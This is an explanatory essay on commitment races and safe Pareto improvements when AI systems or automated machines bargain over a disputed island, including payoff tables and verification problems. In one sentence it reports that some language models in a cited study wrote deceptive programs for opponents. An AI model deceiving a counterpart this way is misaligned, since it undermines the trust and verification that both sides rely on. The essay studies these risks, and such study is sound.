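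Other programs look at behaviour instead of exact wording. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will find the proof and cooperate. Another version simulates its opponent and copies the result. The opponent may be simulating it in turn, so in a small fraction of cases the program cooperates without simulating anything, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. If the fraction is 5%, the chain runs through about 20 programs on average. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number can grow without limit. The nuclear powers would face the same problem if each tried to simulate all the others.

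Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that, roughly, conditional commitments can make any achievable result stable if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the island game, a side can guarantee itself −1 by yielding, so the stable results include both a coin toss and A taking the island every time. This matters for Chicken because, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, neither driver will see a coin toss as an improvement if each expects the other to swerve. Each may also claim to expect this in order to get a better deal.

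The race can also return. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes one way. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. They could avoid a conflict by agreeing to drop their demands if the two prove incompatible. But each might fear that an opponent who knew this would demand more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

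### What learning agents have managed

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tested a form of conditional commitment that doesn't require agents to read each other's code. On each turn, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with this procedure learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, while agents trained independently without it learned to defect. The agents trained with the procedure also refused to commit and defected if their partner kept proposing to defect.

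A second experiment is closer to the island dispute. In any single turn, one agent could gain only if the other lost, so no one-turn agreement could help both. When the agents could commit several turns ahead, they learned to alternate wins. Two states could similarly alternate control of an island, which would give each an average of 0 in the Chicken payoffs. But the software in the experiment enforced every agreement, and no authority can enforce agreements between two nuclear powers.

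Agents that do read each other's strategies need strategies they can understand. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network is hard to read because it can consist of millions of numbers, and rearranging its internal units changes those numbers without changing its behaviour. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write strategies as ordinary code and revise them in response to the partner's code. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three coordination games, but their performance in a food-gathering task was unstable. The agents shared a goal in all these tasks, so neither had reason to deceive the other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested models in other games, and some of the models wrote deceptive programs.

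Two militaries would have to exchange programs before either program took effect, and confirm that the code they read was the code connected to the missiles. That is as hard to verify as an automated threat. They would also have to understand the code. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, so both sides would have to use short programs of a restricted kind, which are easier to check. Short programs would also make it easier for an enemy to learn which sensors to deceive.

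### Making a collision less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a less ambitious approach, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to the instructions given to delegates that leaves every party at least as well off, however the delegates would have played. The parties can leave the contest over the island as it is and make its worst outcome less destructive, without having to agree on who should get the island or predict who would have won it.

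DiGiovanni's main examples are simulated conflict and surrogate goals. In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. He mentions single combat between champions as a partial precedent. With a surrogate goal, a party gives its delegate a new goal, so that an opponent will threaten that instead of what the party really values. A state might instruct its negotiating system to treat the loss of an empty decoy town like the loss of a city. An enemy who threatened the decoy would get the same concessions as one who threatened a city, but carrying out the threat would kill nobody.

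A change to the island game shows both the attraction and the danger of this approach. Suppose each side adds a clause that makes its machine destroy an evacuated base instead of cities if both machines stand firm and both contain the clause. The payoff from a collision then rises from −10 to −3.

If the delegates keep standing firm 10% of the time, they still collide in 1% of games, but each side's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.03. If they respond to the smaller loss from a collision, they stand firm more often. Standing firm is now worth 1 − 4*p* and yielding is worth −*p*, so *p* is one third in the new mixed equilibrium. The delegates then collide in 11% of games, and each side's expected payoff falls to −0.33.

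| Loss from a collision | Payoff if delegates still stand firm 10% of the time | How often they stand firm if they respond | Chance of collision if they respond | Payoff if they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 20% | 4% | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 33% | 11% | −0.33 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% | −1.00 |

With a loss of 3, both sides benefit as long as the delegates stand firm less than about 18% of the time. The response is even larger if each side has one secret chance to bind itself before playing. Under the earlier model of that race, the collision rate would rise from 2% to 20%.

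This resembles the problem of insured drivers who take less care. The solution is for the delegates to keep behaving as if a collision still meant a loss of 10. A fixed program can easily do this because its owners only have to leave its decision rule alone. But the people who write the rule know about the new clause, and they may make the rule more aggressive before they install it.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions meant to prevent this. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demands as if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. A government could meet the first condition and break the second. If it expected a collision to do little damage, it might write a program that demands 60% whether or not its rival has the clause, but it would have demanded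 only 50% had it known the rival would refuse. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear exactly which condition the other side would insist on.

His worked example resembles Kahn's machine. Two AI systems are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each then adds a renegotiation clause, under which, if both have such a clause and their demands conflict, they will try to seize control without using a doomsday device. Their demands don't change and they still fight, but the fight no longer has to destroy everything.

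*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies clauses of this kind. A summary of the work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, reports that under certain conditions, agents sufficiently transparent to each other have reason to adopt strategies that guarantee each an outcome at least as good as its least preferred agreement. In the island game, that means nobody does worse than −1. But −1 is also the value in the last row of the table, where standing firm is never worse than yielding. If the delegates take the guarantee into account, both can stand firm every time and get −1, which is ten times worse than the original average. The guarantee is valuable only if it doesn't lead the delegates to make tougher demands.

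The two sides might also want different improvements. A state with a strong army might propose a simulated war while its rival proposes a coin toss, and they could fail to agree even though either would be better than fighting. In a later 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this problem among the obstacles to adoption, along with the temptation to demand more and the possibility of gaining by signalling aggressiveness.

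Making collisions less destructive can also weaken deterrence. If an aggressor stands to lose only 3, deterring him takes a one in four chance of retaliation instead of one in eleven. The clause should therefore cover only conflicting demands and leave the response to a nuclear attack unchanged.

To rely on the clause, each military would have to verify that the other's machine contained it and would follow it when neither side backed down. DiGiovanni's framework also requires each to know what demand the other would have programmed without the clause. That is much harder than checking the current demand, because the evidence may be an earlier draft or a conversation among officials. A simulated war would also require both sides to reveal their real strength, and the loser might decide to fight anyway.

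### Preserving the contest

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do, without examining anyone's software or intentions. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10.

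The countries could also get a larger total payoff through an arrangement that neither would choose alone. If both claimed the entire seaway, including each other's waters, and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. A country that made this wider claim by itself would cause international outrage and lose badly. If they commit jointly, they can use the larger total to compensate the country that gets −1.

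The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have already agreed what each combination will mean. If only one paper has "navy" on it, both countries claim the whole seaway, and a lottery gives the country that wrote it a two in three chance of being the one to send its navy. The averages are then 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. Two announcements bring 3.2 each instead of 2. Two navies should bring −4 each, which the countries could achieve by tossing a coin between joint control and war. (The paper prints −5.5 here, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives −4.)

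Every payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2. This rescaling doesn't change the strategic incentives, so the countries have no reason to write "navy" more often than they would have sent a navy. That avoids the problem with the −3 collision, where only one payoff changed. But because of the coin toss, half of the collisions are still real wars.

This method cannot improve the plain island game. The three peaceful outcomes all have a total payoff of 0, the largest possible, so neither side can gain in any of them unless the other loses. Their payoffs must therefore stay the same, and a rescaling that leaves 1 and −1 unchanged also leaves −10 unchanged. The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld proves a more general version of this result for two-player games. Payments between the sides don't help in the island game either, because they leave the total at 0.

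The paper proposes that the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the token outcome. In the island game, the two states could agree that if both states' papers have "stand firm" on them, neither will fight, but each will pay the outsider a sum as painful as losing 10. If the outsider expects this to happen 1% of the time, it will pay each state up to 0.1 in advance. At that price, each state's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 0, and its incentives do not change.

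But no court could collect such a fine from a nuclear power. Promises that observers can check afterwards work well when breaking them leads to a lawsuit or a bad reputation. Two militaries could use existing cryptographic methods to agree on a fair lottery, and they could see at once whether a navy had left port. However, if they had promised not to launch missiles, a violation might become visible only after it was too late.

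### The boomerang protocol

A fourth proposal gives each side a last chance to withdraw. A researcher suggested the "boomerang" protocol in response to Kokotajlo's post. The name refers to a steering wheel that comes back after a driver throws it out of the window. The protocol has three basic rules:

1. Everyone publishes commitments on a shared system that records the time. No commitment becomes binding until a fixed waiting period has passed.
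2. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Nobody reveals these decisions until the commitments take effect. Anyone who learns one early gains the power to cancel that commitment.
3. A party whose commitment takes effect later can make its decision depend on the earlier one.

In the example, each driver loses 100 in a crash, loses 20 by swerving, and gains 10 by winning. One second into the game, Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight. Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. In ordinary Chicken they would be certain to crash, but here each has a minute to reconsider, and both now know that Alice committed first. Bob submits a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves.

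Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a commitment Bob makes later, if Bob allows it. Bob can then offer a deal in which both stop, he publicly calls her the braver driver, and he pays her 1. She gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. The waiting period gives them time to find a better deal than the one they reached in haste.

If two states in the island game were equally likely to register first, and the second always gave way, each would average 0, which is better than the −0.2 they get with one secret chance to commit. But the first to register still wins, so the protocol only moves the race to the start, when the states register. The protocol also gives the side that registers second a safe alternative, but that side may still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

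Commitments made outside the shared system are a greater weakness. The protocol's designer considers this the hardest part and hopes that parties will use the system because everyone else does. A state could instead switch on a secret machine, as the Soviet Union did, or announce its final decision and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it in sealed form. Two militaries would therefore have to verify that neither had binding launch instructions outside the system. Proving that no such instructions exist anywhere in a large military is much harder than inspecting a registered machine.

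### Whether a pause invites a first strike

The simplest military counterpart is a mandatory wait between switching on a retaliation system and allowing it to fire. In the example of the two flags, each state set its machine to launch unless its own flag was on the pole. If each had been required to announce its machine and then wait a week, the second state would have learned of the conflict before either was bound.

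If A announces a waiting period, B also learns exactly how long it has to attack before A's machine is ready. B's incentive to attack during that time depends on what the machine will do once it is on, and on whether A can retaliate without it. If the machine will only answer attacks, a peaceful B loses nothing by letting the week pass. With the usual payoffs, B has reason to strike only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in eleven (about 9%), the same threshold as before A's announcement.

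If the machine will take the island, B loses 1 by waiting, so B has reason to strike if the chance of retaliation is below 18%. If the machine will enforce demands that would make B lose 5, that threshold rises to 55%. A waiting period is therefore fairly safe for a system that only responds to attacks, if its owner already has secure weapons. It is much more dangerous for a system that enforces demands, even though those commitments most need time for reconsideration.

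A different pause comes between the trigger and the launch. It gives people time to discover a false trigger, but it also gives a real attacker time to destroy what is left. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance each hour of destroying the launch system, and the owner's staff have a 50% chance each hour of recognising a false trigger.

| Pause before launch | Chance that the system survives a real attack | Share of false triggers caught |
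|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 53% | 98% |
| 24 hours | 8% | Almost all |

A six-hour pause would prevent nearly all false launches and still leave retaliation far more likely than the payoffs require for deterrence. A full day would be too long, because the chance of retaliation would fall to 8%, just below the required one in eleven. These rates are invented, but they show that a pause need not invite an attack if the weapons and the people controlling them can survive for several hours. Even an hour could be too long for states that expect to lose their missiles in the first 15 or 30 minutes, which are also the states most tempted to automate.

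Like an override, a pause before enforcing a demand reduces the owner's leverage, because the opponent can use the time to persuade or frighten the owner into stopping the machine.

To check a pause that exists only in software, each military would have to know that the other's clock was accurate and that no hidden command could skip the wait. A physical delay would be easier to inspect. If warheads were stored several hours from their missiles, inspectors could count them and put seals on the storehouse doors, though they would still have to rule out hidden warheads. If one side began moving its warheads back during a crisis, the other would have reason to hurry to do the same, because whichever finished first would briefly be able to attack a rival that was not ready to respond.
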